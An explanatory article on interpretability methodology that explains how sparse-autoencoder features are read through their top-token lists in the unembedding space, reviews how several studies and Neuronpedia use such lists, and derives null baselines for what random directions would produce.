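# Null baselines for reading meaning off a feature's output weights

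## What are a feature's output weights, and what is a null baseline?

A feature is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. It has one output weight for each word or word fragment the model can produce, which measures how strongly the feature pushes the model towards or away from that word. Researchers often sort these weights, list the ten or so words at the top, and describe the feature by what those words have in common. A null baseline is the result the same procedure would give if the feature meant nothing. Without one, it is hard to judge how much evidence the top words provide about the feature's meaning.

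### From text to token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

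The model keeps a running vector at each position. It starts as a vector for the token at that position (the token's embedding), and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the normalised stream.

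The stream is a sum, so whatever one component adds stays until the end unless a later layer cancels it. One can therefore multiply a single piece of the sum by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises.

Which pieces should one take? Single neurons turn out to be poor candidates. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector *x* from a few active features at a time:

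x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature *i*, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training only rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. As Bricken and colleagues point out, it does not use dᵢ's effect on the model's output. The output effects can therefore serve as a check on the features, which is a large part of why people study these effects.

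The token scores of a feature are the product of the unembedding matrix and its decoder vector. For a token *t* with unembedding vector uₜ, the score is

sₜ = uₜ · d

No text goes through the model at any point. The projection is older than its use on SAEs: Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied it to the weights of ordinary feed-forward layers, and Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended it to all the weights of a model. (When an autoencoder works on a layer's neurons and not on the residual stream, as in Bricken and colleagues' case, there is one more step. They first multiply the decoder vector by that layer's output weights, to find what it writes into the stream.)

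Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a two-dimensional residual stream, and a feature has the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6). The token *cat* has the unembedding vector (3, 1), so its score is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. We compute the other four tokens' scores the same way.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Token score | Score minus the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
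| dog | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Paris | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| the | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| seven | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | −2.6 |

With lists of length two, the top-token list is *cat*, *dog* and the bottom-token list is *seven*, *the*. Most people would call this a pet feature without checking further.

The last column shifts the scores so that their median is zero, because the sign of a raw score means little. Adding the same constant to every token's score doesn't change the softmax output, so the scores have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's scores in this way. In the toy case, the shift changes *the* from slightly promoted to slightly suppressed but keeps the tokens in the same order.

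Lists from real models can look just as neat. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) prints the top ten tokens for several features in layer 27 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. One feature's list includes *freezer*, *refrigeration*, *ice*, *chilled* and *coldest*. Another's includes *Ex*, *EX*, *exh* and *eks*, which are related more by spelling than by meaning. Both features come from a sample that had already passed three numerical tests for tidy lists, so a typical feature's list may be much messier.

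### Three calculations that share a matrix

The token scores in the table depend only on the weights, so they are the same on every prompt and would be the same even if the feature never activated.

Direct logit attribution is about a single prompt. It splits the model's output scores into the parts that each component adds directly, ignoring effects that pass through later layers. If a feature has activation *z*, and the final normalisation divides the stream by σ at that position, the feature's part of the logit for token *t* is

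z × sₜ / σ

If the toy feature is active at strength 4 and σ is 10, it adds 4 × 3.0 / 10 = 1.2 to the logit of *cat*. On a prompt where its activation is zero, it adds nothing, even if its list of top tokens looks coherent.

The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at some layer by the unembedding matrix, as though that layer were the last. The result is a provisional prediction of the next token, with contributions from every feature active at that position. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method is unreliable and gives implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. Part of the problem is what the paper calls representational drift, which means that the same content may take a different form at different depths. Drift is also a concern for the token scores of an early-layer feature, because the unembedding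 matrix fits the form that content takes at the end of the model.

Researchers use these names interchangeably. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) gives "direct logit attribution" as another name for logit lens analysis. The research group EleutherAI multiplies decoder vectors by the unembedding matrix and calls this equivalent to the logit lens. This is understandable because the matrix is the same each time, but the input vectors differ, and so do the questions the results bear on. For example, evidence that the logit lens tracks a model's predictions well applies to whole activations on real prompts, and doesn't show that the list for one decoder vector means anything.

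### The final normalisation

Before the unembedding, most language models apply layer normalisation to the stream:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries and σ is their standard deviation. The vectors γ and β hold one learned number per dimension, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean. Elhage and colleagues observe that everything here except the division by σ is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights.

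The division is a problem because the model computes σ from the whole stream, and a decoder vector is only one piece of it. Liu and Deng apply the final normalisation to each decoder vector by itself, so σ becomes the spread of that one vector. They state that this is an approximation. It doesn't change the order of a single feature's list, because every score in the list is divided by the same positive number.

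The learned weights γ are another matter. They stretch some dimensions more than others, so including them or leaving them out can reorder the list. Dar and colleagues justify ignoring normalisation on the ground that it changes only the size of an update and not its direction. That is true of the division. It is not true of γ, unless someone has already multiplied γ into the unembedding matrix. (β needs care as well. It enters the model's output once, but anyone who runs every decoder vector through the full formula adds the same β-dependent scores to every feature's list.)

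A deeper difficulty is that σ depends on the feature itself. The toy model shows this if its normalisation divides by the length of the vector. At activation 4 the feature writes (3.2, 2.4). Suppose the rest of the stream sums to (2.8, 5.6), so the total is (6, 8), with length 10. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed at 10 and gives the feature contributions of 1.20 to *cat*, 1.12 to *dog* and 0.08 to *the*.

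If we remove the feature and normalise again, the remaining vector has a length of about 6.3, so the model divides by 6.3 instead of 10 and the other components' contributions count for more. The feature's true direct effect, which is the difference between the logits with and without it, is 0.36 for *cat*, 0.25 for *the* and 0.12 for *dog*. These values are much smaller than before, and *the* now ranks above *dog*. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem because one feature makes up a large share of the stream, but the mechanism is the same in a real model.

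Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the fixed-divisor estimate with the true direct effect for attention heads, the components that move information between positions, in GPT-2 Small. They calculated the true effect by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the estimate differed from the true effect by about 49 per cent of the true effect's size on average. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the difference was zero.

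That is a big error, but it is not an error rate for top-token lists, because Baroni and colleagues measured whole heads, and only the logit of the correct next token. Liu and Deng compared scores with and without the per-feature normalisation and found average rank correlations between 0.876 and 0.985. This is somewhat reassuring, but they ran the check on attention scores, and token scores within a single list could behave differently.

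### Why a list needs a baseline

If we choose the toy model's decoder vector by picking a random direction, it might point left, at (−1, 0). The token scores would then be 2 for *seven*, 1 for *Paris*, −1 for *the*, −2 for *dog* and −3 for *cat*. Any set of different scores has a largest and a second largest, so there will always be a top two. A reader could still find a theme in *seven* and *Paris*, such as the seventh arrondissement, even though the direction was random.

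A real vocabulary makes this easier, because the top ten tokens in GPT-2 are the extremes of about 50,000 scores, and readers have long practice at finding connections between words. Dar and colleagues note that a sorted list of 50,000 tokens is impractical to read, so people keep only the top few. That is sensible, but readers then never see the tokens further down that might not fit the pattern.

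The same problem occurs in other sciences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to be significantly related to emotion. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to appear significant by chance. The paper reports the same problem in BERT, a Google language model. When BERT's weights are set at random and it is given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal measurements still correlate "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

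Results like these are false positives, findings where there is nothing to find. To know how often a method produces them, one needs a null baseline: the distribution that a measurement would have if the feature had no meaning of the kind claimed. One way to build it is a random-direction control, which means drawing random vectors and putting them through exactly the same procedure as the feature. The p-value is then the probability, under the null baseline, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If 20 random directions in 1,000 do as well as the feature, p is about 0.02. (This is not the probability that the feature is meaningless. That would also depend on how common meaningful features are to begin with.)

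The toy model is small enough to calculate exactly how often a random direction would put *cat* and *dog* in the top two, as the pet feature does. Every direction from about 18 degrees below the rightward horizontal to 76 degrees above it does so. That is 94 degrees out of 360, so p is 0.26. Drawing two tokens at random would produce the pair only 10 per cent of the time. A random direction produces it more often because the vectors for *cat* and *dog* point roughly the same way, so a direction that favours one tends to favour the other. Even this p-value makes the evidence for the pet feature look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the reader had settled on pets in advance. A reader who would also have accepted *seven* and *Paris* will find themes more often than that.

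The number of features also matters. Liu and Deng's autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B have 16,384 features each. Even if every feature in one were meaningless, about 820 would pass a test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a figure showing only the best dozen would look convincing.

The right baseline depends on what the list of tokens is meant to show. People use these lists to support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the list is unusual, meaning that its scores or tokens differ from those a meaningless direction would give. The second is that the list is coherent, meaning that a reader can see what its tokens have in common. The third, and most ambitious, is that the list describes what the feature does in the model. EleutherAI makes this third claim when it writes that the top promoted tokens "capture a feature's causal effects".

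One of these claims can be true when another is false. The toy list is coherent without being unusual. A list can also be very unusual, with a few enormous scores, but consist of fragments that nobody can make sense of. And a list can be both unusual and coherent while the feature does something else, or almost nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the general mistake a mismatch between estimand and claim, meaning that the quantity someone measured is not the one the conclusion is about.

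Bricken and colleagues' best-known example is a feature that is active on Arabic script. Most of its token scores are near zero, but a small separate cluster is much higher and apparently consists of Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. They recognised that such scores could overstate how much the model uses a feature. The scores might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the feature might be active only where other features had already made those tokens extremely unlikely, or the approximation of the normalisation might be poor. So they tested this by removing the feature on real text, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, as they would expect from the scores. Their model had only one layer, though, so there was almost nothing between the feature and the output. In a deeper model, much of a feature's effect may pass through later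 layers, and token scores don't measure that part.

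## What do researchers conclude from top-token lists, and what controls do they report?

Researchers can look up a feature's token list in seconds on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the insides of language models. The site offers search over 50 million features and other vectors. A feature's page usually has a short label, passages of text that activate the feature, and two columns of ten tokens with their scores. The top-token list is headed "positive logits" and the bottom-token list "negative logits".

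### Lists and labels on Neuronpedia

Some of these lists need little interpretation. For one feature, Neuronpedia shows *Max*, *MAX*, *maximum*, *maximal* and the Japanese *マックス* at the top, with scores from 2.39 to 3.48. The bottom list includes *piel*, *instrument*, *ComponentModel* and *Pellegrini*, which have no obvious connection and all score around −0.3. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its top scores shouldn't tend to be larger in magnitude than its bottom scores. Here they are about ten times larger, which is some evidence that the list is unusual, regardless of what the tokens mean.

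Other pages are much less clear. A feature in layer 27 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has the label *say "promoted"*. Its top list on Neuronpedia includes *atched*, *.clients*, *PCIe*, *enthusi* and *misconduct*, and the word *promoted* is in neither the top nor the bottom list. The top scores run from 0.06 to 0.08 and the bottom ones from −0.06 to −0.07. Raw scores aren't comparable between models, so their small size isn't evidence by itself, but the two ends are about as evenly balanced as one would expect for a random vector. A third feature, in Gemma-2-2B, has the label "Explaining". Its top list contains *express*, *clearly*, *explain* and *tell*, but also *imu*, *open* and *fit*. The label fits only the top tokens, although the bottom scores are larger in size, reaching −0.72 against 0.49 at the top.

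Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* on Neuronpedia's blog, describes how the site generates labels like *say "promoted"*. A language model receives the tokens on which the feature is most active, the tokens that immediately follow them in the text, and the top-token list. If the following tokens share a pattern, the model answers "say" plus the pattern. A "say X" label can therefore rest entirely on real text, even when the token list next to it has nothing to do with X. According to the settings page for this method, which Neuronpedia calls *np_max-act-logits*, the list contains ten tokens. Neither that page nor Lin mentions showing the model any suppressed tokens.

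Lin gives one example where the top-token list was useful and one where it wasn't. An older labelling method had described the first feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method labelled it "cities" because its top tokens were cities. The second feature was labelled "say 8" because every following token was the number 8, though Lin notes that the top tokens had no connection with 8. The procedure is a sensible way to get usable labels, but it can't show how often the lists are uninformative, because a list counts in a label's favour when it fits and is ignored when it doesn't.

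A few published labels accidentally include the labelling model's reasoning, which shows how it handles a poor list of top tokens. For one Neuronpedia feature, the top tokens were fragments of Arabic, Telugu and Chinese along with *is* and *tais*, and the reasoning continues with "Let's look for commonalities". For another, the model had already inferred from the text that the feature marks the openings of famous titles, and it then looked for a way to fit in a list containing *of*, *quiero*, *Sincerely* and *thereof*.

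In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) read the site's lists with more confidence. Their method reduces copying of copyrighted text by switching off features that are more active on such text. For six features, they print the top and bottom tokens, taking the top tokens to be the feature's "preferred concepts" and the bottom tokens to be the concepts it inhibits. This works well for a feature whose top tokens include *analysis*, *analyze* and *analyses*. It works less well for a feature they interpret as relating to *great* and *grand*, whose top tokens include *TargetException*, *OGND* and *foglal*.

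Three of the six bottom lists contain words from old books with the long s misread as an f, such as *poffible*, *pleafure* and *ainfi*. These tokens probably end up at the extremes of many lists whatever the feature is, since three different features are unlikely to all inhibit eighteenth-century spelling. Computing the same lists for a handful of random directions would be enough to check this.

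### VocabProj: from a list to a description

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) automated the reading of top-token lists with a procedure called VocabProj. The usual procedure, which they call MaxAct, gives a language model the passages that most activate a feature and asks for a description. They object that this describes what activates the feature and may miss how the feature affects the output.

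VocabProj starts by normalising the feature's vector and calculating its token scores. The researchers estimate that this takes a hundred to a thousand times less computation than MaxAct, even if MaxAct searches only 25,000 short passages.

Making a top-token list requires choosing a feature vector and a token matrix. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, and a decoder vector. The model has an embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, and an unembedding matrix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the four combinations on 140 features, then compared the two token matrices on 700 more, and chose the decoder vector and the unembedding matrix. In the larger comparison, 41 per cent of the descriptions made with the unembedding matrix passed their test on Gemma-2 2B, against 37 per cent with the embedding matrix. The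 figures were 14 and 12 per cent on Llama-3.1 8B and 20 and 13 per cent on GPT-2 small, and the confidence intervals overlap for all three models. The test was also an odd choice for studying output weights, because it measured how well a description predicts what activates the feature. The better argument for their choice is that the model itself uses the decoder vector and the unembedding matrix to produce output.

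Next, they give the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They tell it that the tokens relate to a vector and may include noise, and ask for "a cohesive theme or concept shared by the most relevant tokens". They also tell it to disregard the noise and avoid generic answers, but they don't give it the option of answering that there is no theme. A capable model with 100 tokens to choose from and permission to ignore any of them will probably find a theme. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones, so a description could name a concept that the feature makes less likely.

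They score each description in two ways:

- For the input test, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.
- For the output test, they steer the model, which means forcing the feature to a chosen activation while the model writes. They collect 12 short continuations this way, and 12 more for each of two other features picked at random. GPT-4o mini then has to choose which of the three sets matches the description. A blind guess would be right a third of the time.

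The input test has no such simple chance level. If the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, the two averages tie and the description fails, so a useless description would pass less than half the time. EleutherAI also includes promoted tokens in its labelling prompt, and it likewise grades its labels on whether they predict which passages activate the feature.

In the paper's main comparison, on features from Gemma-2 2B and two versions of Llama-3.1 8B, VocabProj did better than MaxAct on the output test and worse on the input test, often by wide margins. Its advantage on the output test was less consistent in the appendix results. There, VocabProj scored lower than MaxAct on GPT-2 small's residual-stream features (42.8 per cent to 44.1) and on features of Llama-3.1 8B's feed-forward layers (48.2 to 49.6). It scored higher only on GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers (38.3 to 34.0), where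 the confidence intervals overlap. Combining the sources usually worked better than using any one of them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. They judged the descriptions similar for 41 per cent of the features and saw no clear relation for 13 per cent. For the rest, the two descriptions covered different aspects of the feature, or the token list gave a broader version of the same concept. Since they included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, agreement among all features is probably lower.

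Their most surprising result concerns "dead" features, which had never activated on the text that Neuronpedia used. They built 1,600 prompts for each feature from its VocabProj description and tokens, and from those of a related method that records which tokens change most when the feature is turned up. Of the dead residual-stream features, 62 per cent activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9 per cent of those in feed-forward layers. For most of the features that activated, a prompt with a single listed token was enough. This suggests that the lists contain information about what activates a feature. A comparison set of prompts made from random vocabulary tokens would make the evidence stronger, because 1,600 unusual prompts might activate some features whatever they contain.

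### Choosing features to steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use token lists to decide which features are worth steering with. Based on earlier work with such projections, they treat a feature's top 20 tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role". They don't use suppressed tokens. They also don't judge whether the list is coherent, because their scores only count exact matches with its tokens.

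The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature in real text that also appear in its list. For the output score, they run the model on the phrase "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of size *V*, they calculate

(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value of the same expression without steering. A score near 0.8 therefore means that one of the listed tokens has become by far the likeliest next token.

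Two of their examples have equally tidy lists. A layer 8 feature lists spellings of *primary* and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A layer 22 feature lists forms of *hair* and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The first list is a good guide to what activates its feature but a poor guide to what the feature makes the model write, which is hard to reconcile with treating every list as faithful.

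To choose features, they discard those with low output scores. A threshold of 0.01 removes about 60 per cent of them. The average number of listed tokens in each steered text then rises by about 0.4, from a starting point of 0.5 to 0.6. As a control, they kept random sets of features of the same size, and this brought no significant improvement. The control shows that the output score picks out something that random selection doesn't. It leaves the lists themselves untested, because the list defines both the score and the measure of success. (Filtering also improved results on AxBench, a separate benchmark of steering methods.)

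Arad and colleagues also address the concern that projections are unreliable in early layers, replying that many features have high input scores as early as layers 0 and 1. But their model, Gemma-2, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the residual stream in the first layers may still be close to the token's embedding. If so, a random vector would also tend to be most active on tokens near the top of its own list. Input scores for random vectors would show how much of the overlap comes from this.

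### Lists as one source among several

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, study a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. To learn what each of the 128 experts in one layer is for, they trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the layer's output, identified which experts drive each feature, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label up to 2,000 features per expert.

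For each feature, GPT-5.5 receives ten passages that activate it, the ten most boosted and ten most suppressed tokens with their scores, and the layer's depth. For features that mainly affect the output, GPT-5.5 answers in the form "Say X" or "Don't Say X". The prompt is more careful than VocabProj's. It warns that token scores can be noisy, especially in earlier layers, and allows the answer "Uninterpretable". The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 gave that answer.

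For one expert, 86.7 per cent of the labels are about Java development, compared with 1.9 per cent in a random sample of features from the other experts. This is convincing evidence that the expert's features differ from the others', but it doesn't show what the token lists contributed, because GPT-5.5 might have produced the same labels from the passages alone. One could test this by giving the model a feature's real passages with the token list of a random vector.

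*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, presents vocabulary projection as a standard tool. Its example is a feature with high scores for *Food* and *food*, which it interprets as encoding the concept of food. The survey classes this kind of evidence as correlational. It also warns that vectors from the middle of a model may not share a space with the output vocabulary, but it doesn't address whether a token list could look meaningful by chance. It discusses controls for probing, where researchers train a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations, but names none for token lists.

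### The reported controls side by side

The table covers only the works discussed here, which are too few to represent the whole field.

| Work | Tokens read | Suppressed tokens used? | Who finds the theme? | Random-direction control on the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia labels | Top 10 | No | A language model | None described |
| Zhang and colleagues, copyright study | Top 10 and bottom 10 | Yes | The authors | None reported |
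| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Top 50 and bottom 50 | Yes, without telling them apart | GPT-4o mini | None; they compare steered text from two random features |
| Arad and colleagues | Top 20 | No | Nobody; the scores count exact matches | None in the selection experiments; they compare random sets of features |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Top 10 and bottom 10 | Yes | GPT-5.5 | None; they compare labels from other experts' features |
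| Zhang and colleagues, survey | Not specified | Not for these features | The reader | None named |

The random comparisons in the last column all use real features, so they can show that a description fits one feature better than another, but not what the same procedure would produce from a vector with no meaning.

For VocabProj, this matters even for the output test. Its chance level of one in three is right only if a meaningless vector's description has no connection with the text that the vector steers. Steering along any vector near the end of the model directly raises the tokens at the top of that vector's list. If GPT-4o mini's description mentions some of those tokens, the judge may recognise them in the text, so the real chance level could be higher than one in three. Measuring it would mean putting a few hundred random vectors through the whole procedure, which would be little extra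 work given that Gur-Arieh and colleagues put 4,160 features through it for Gemma-2 alone.

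## What does the token list of a random direction look like?

The simplest null baseline is the token list of a random vector. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists ten of the tokens nearest to a random vector in GPT-2 medium: *ranch*, *aval*, *neighb*, *Station*, *uden*, *onial*, *bys*, *bet*, *sig* and *onet*. Nearness and token score differ only in how they treat the length of each token's vector, so a top-token list would be similar. Most people would call these tokens noise, although a determined reader might link *ranch* and *Station* because Australians call a large ranch a station.

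Some random vectors give tidier lists than this. Lists from random vectors look the way they do mostly because a large vocabulary always produces some large scores, and tokens with similar vectors tend to reach the top together.

### Why the scores are normal and correlated

Let *r* be a random vector with one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, and draw each entry independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This distribution is spherical, which means that it favours no direction over any other. The score of token *t* is

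sₜ = uₜ · r = uₜ₁r₁ + uₜ₂r₂ + …

A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Here its mean is 0, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is the squared length of uₜ.

To find the covariance of two tokens' scores, multiply their two sums together and take the average of each term. The average of rⱼrₖ is 1 when *j* and *k* are the same and 0 when they differ, so only the matching terms remain:

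cov(sₜ, sᵥ) = uₜ₁uᵥ₁ + uₜ₂uᵥ₂ + … = uₜ · uᵥ

Dividing this by the two standard deviations, which are the lengths of the two vectors, gives the correlation:

corr(sₜ, sᵥ) = uₜ · uᵥ / (|uₜ| |uᵥ|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two unembedding vectors, also called their cosine similarity. (If the entries of *r* have a standard deviation of τ instead of 1, every covariance is τ² times as large, but the correlations and the order of the list stay the same.)

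The scores are also jointly normal, because any weighted sum of them is the dot product of *r* with some fixed vector. A jointly normal distribution depends only on its means and covariances, so the unembedding matrix determines the whole null distribution, which is the same for every feature.

In the toy model from the first section, *cat* has the vector (3, 1) and *dog* has (2, 2). Their dot product is 8 and their lengths are 3.16 and 2.83, so their scores have a correlation of 0.89. The correlation for *cat* and *Paris* is −0.14.

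### How large the top scores are by chance

If we assume for now that all token vectors have the same length and that their scores are independent, we can measure every score in standard deviations and estimate how high the top score should be.

Let Q(z) be the probability that a normal variable is more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. Among N scores, an average of N × Q(z) will exceed *z*. The expected top score is very close to the *z* for which N × Q(z) is 0.56, which is e to the power of −0.577, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. This number is less than 1 because the top score is occasionally much higher than usual, which raises its average. For the expected tenth-highest score, N × Q(z) is 9.5.

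GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so for the top score Q(z) must be 0.56 / 50,257, or about 0.000011. For a normal distribution, that corresponds to *z* = 4.24. For the tenth score, Q(z) is 9.5 / 50,257, or about 0.00019, and *z* is 3.55. The same steps give the other rows of the table, and all are within about 0.01 of the exact averages.

| Number of scores | Rank | Q(z) | Expected score, in standard deviations |
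|---|---|---|---|
| 50,257 (one GPT-2 list) | Top | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.24 |
| 50,257 | Tenth | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.55 |
| 256,000 (one Gemma-2 list) | Top | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.59 |
| 256,000 | Tenth | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.96 |
| 4.19 billion (16,384 Gemma-2 lists) | Top | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.32 |

For the top token of a random direction's list in GPT-2, a score four standard deviations above the mean is slightly below average. A token chosen in advance would score that high with a probability of about 1 in 30,000. The bottom-token list has the same expected scores with the sign reversed, from −3.55 to −4.24.

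The expected top score rises slowly with vocabulary size. Gemma-2 has about five times as many tokens as GPT-2, which adds only 0.35 standard deviations. The number of features searched matters more, as the last row of the table shows. If all 16,384 directions in a dictionary were random, the highest score among them would still be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean.

These are averages, and individual lists vary. In GPT-2, the top score of a random direction is between about 3.8 and 4.9 in 95 per cent of draws. A single feature chosen in advance needs a top score of about 4.75 to reach p < 0.05. With Gemma-2's vocabulary, that threshold is about 5.07, or about 6.68 if the feature was picked as the best of 16,384.

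If the tokens' vectors have equal lengths, the probability that at least one of N scores exceeds *z* is at most N × Q(z), whether or not the scores are independent. Correlations between tokens can therefore make the test stricter than necessary, but they can't make these thresholds too low.

A random direction is nearly perpendicular even to its top-ranked token. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 dimensions, so a score of 4.24 standard deviations corresponds to a cosine of 4.24 / √768, or about 0.15. That is an angle of about 81 degrees, and every other token is only slightly further away.

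### Related tokens arrive together

The independence assumption is convenient for calculating the size of the scores, but it gives a misleading picture of which tokens appear in the list. Suppose that a random direction gives *Max* a score of 4.2, and that the score of *max* has a correlation of 0.7 with it. For jointly normal scores with correlation ρ, once we know that one score is *a*, the other has

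mean ρa and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²)

The expected score of *max* is therefore 0.7 × 4.2 = 2.94, with a standard deviation of √0.51 = 0.71. A score of about 3.55 is enough to enter the top ten, which is 0.61, or 0.85 standard deviations, above the expected score. *Max* has about a 20 per cent chance of reaching it, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for an unrelated token.

With a correlation of 0.5, the variant's expected score is 2.1 and its standard deviation is 0.87. To make the list, it must score at least 1.67 standard deviations above its expected score, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. This is still more than 200 times as likely as for an unrelated token.

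| Correlation with a token that scores 4.2 | Expected score | Standard deviation | Chance of entering the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 1.68 | 0.92 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.87 | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 2.94 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 0.60 | 38% |

Common words often have several variants, with and without a capital letter, a leading space or a plural ending. If *Max* has five variants, all correlated with it and with each other at 0.7, there is about an even chance that at least one is also in the top ten, and about a one in four chance that two or more are.

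Two particular variants both join *Max* in about 1 in 13 cases, because most of what lifts one variant up the list also lifts the other. Treating them as separate coincidences would mean multiplying 1 in 5,200 by itself, which gives about 1 in 27 million. A list of variants of one word can therefore result from one coincidence rather than several.

The top tokens of the *Max* feature on Neuronpedia include *Max*, *MAX*, *maximum* and *maximal*. Their agreement is weak evidence that the direction means something, because when one of them scores high, the others are likely to as well. The imbalance between the feature's top and bottom scores is better evidence, because correlated variants don't explain it.

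### How similar are related tokens in real models?

The calculation depends heavily on the correlation, so it matters whether 0.7 is realistic.

There is good reason to expect related tokens to have similar vectors. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) derive how training changes a token's unembedding vector. Each update moves the vector towards the model's internal vectors for contexts where the token actually comes next. The update also moves it away from every context's internal vector, in proportion to the probability the model gives the token in that context. Two tokens that follow the same kinds of text therefore receive similar updates and end up with similar vectors.

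Yao and Xu trained small networks on addition. In some of the tasks, the input vectors for the numbers 11 to 20 ended up in numerical order, with similarity falling as the numbers got further apart. The statistics of the training examples were enough to produce this order. They also trained models with the architecture of Qwen2.5, a Chinese language model, on ordinary text, and found that such statistics captured the strongest similarities between tokens particularly well.

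Lee and colleagues' examples from GPT-2 medium fit this explanation. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the results apply directly to token scores. The nearest neighbours of *56* include *57*, *58*, *54* and *55*, those of *Nissan* include *Mazda*, *Hyundai* and *Toyota*, and those of *police* include *cops*, *Officers* and *NYPD*. Tokens also cluster by spelling, as with *Z*, whose neighbours include *ze*, *zag*, *zig* and *zipper*. A list such as *Ex*, *EX*, *exh* and *eks*, which Liu and Deng reported for a Gemma-2 feature, may therefore be consistent because of how the vocabulary's token vectors are arranged.

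Not all tokens have such coherent neighbours. Lee and colleagues took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token and counted the dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of their variation, which is lower when the neighbours are tightly organised. The count was 508 for *56*, 577 for *police* and 599 for *Nissan*, compared with an average of 605 for the neighbours of random vectors. For the fragment *oit* it was 635, and its neighbours included *Ire*, *mathemat*, *yip* and *FontSize*. Lee and colleagues inspected a sample of tokens and describe the link between low counts and coherent neighbours as rough. If it holds, a random direction that happens to score a number highly is more likely to give a coherent list than one that scores a fragment like *oit* highly.

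*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports a similar result for about 150,000 token vectors. It estimates their correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the number of nearby pairs grows as the allowed distance increases. The estimate was substantially lower than for random vectors in a space of the same size. This supports the point that tokens are not scattered independently, but it doesn't measure how correlated any two variants are.

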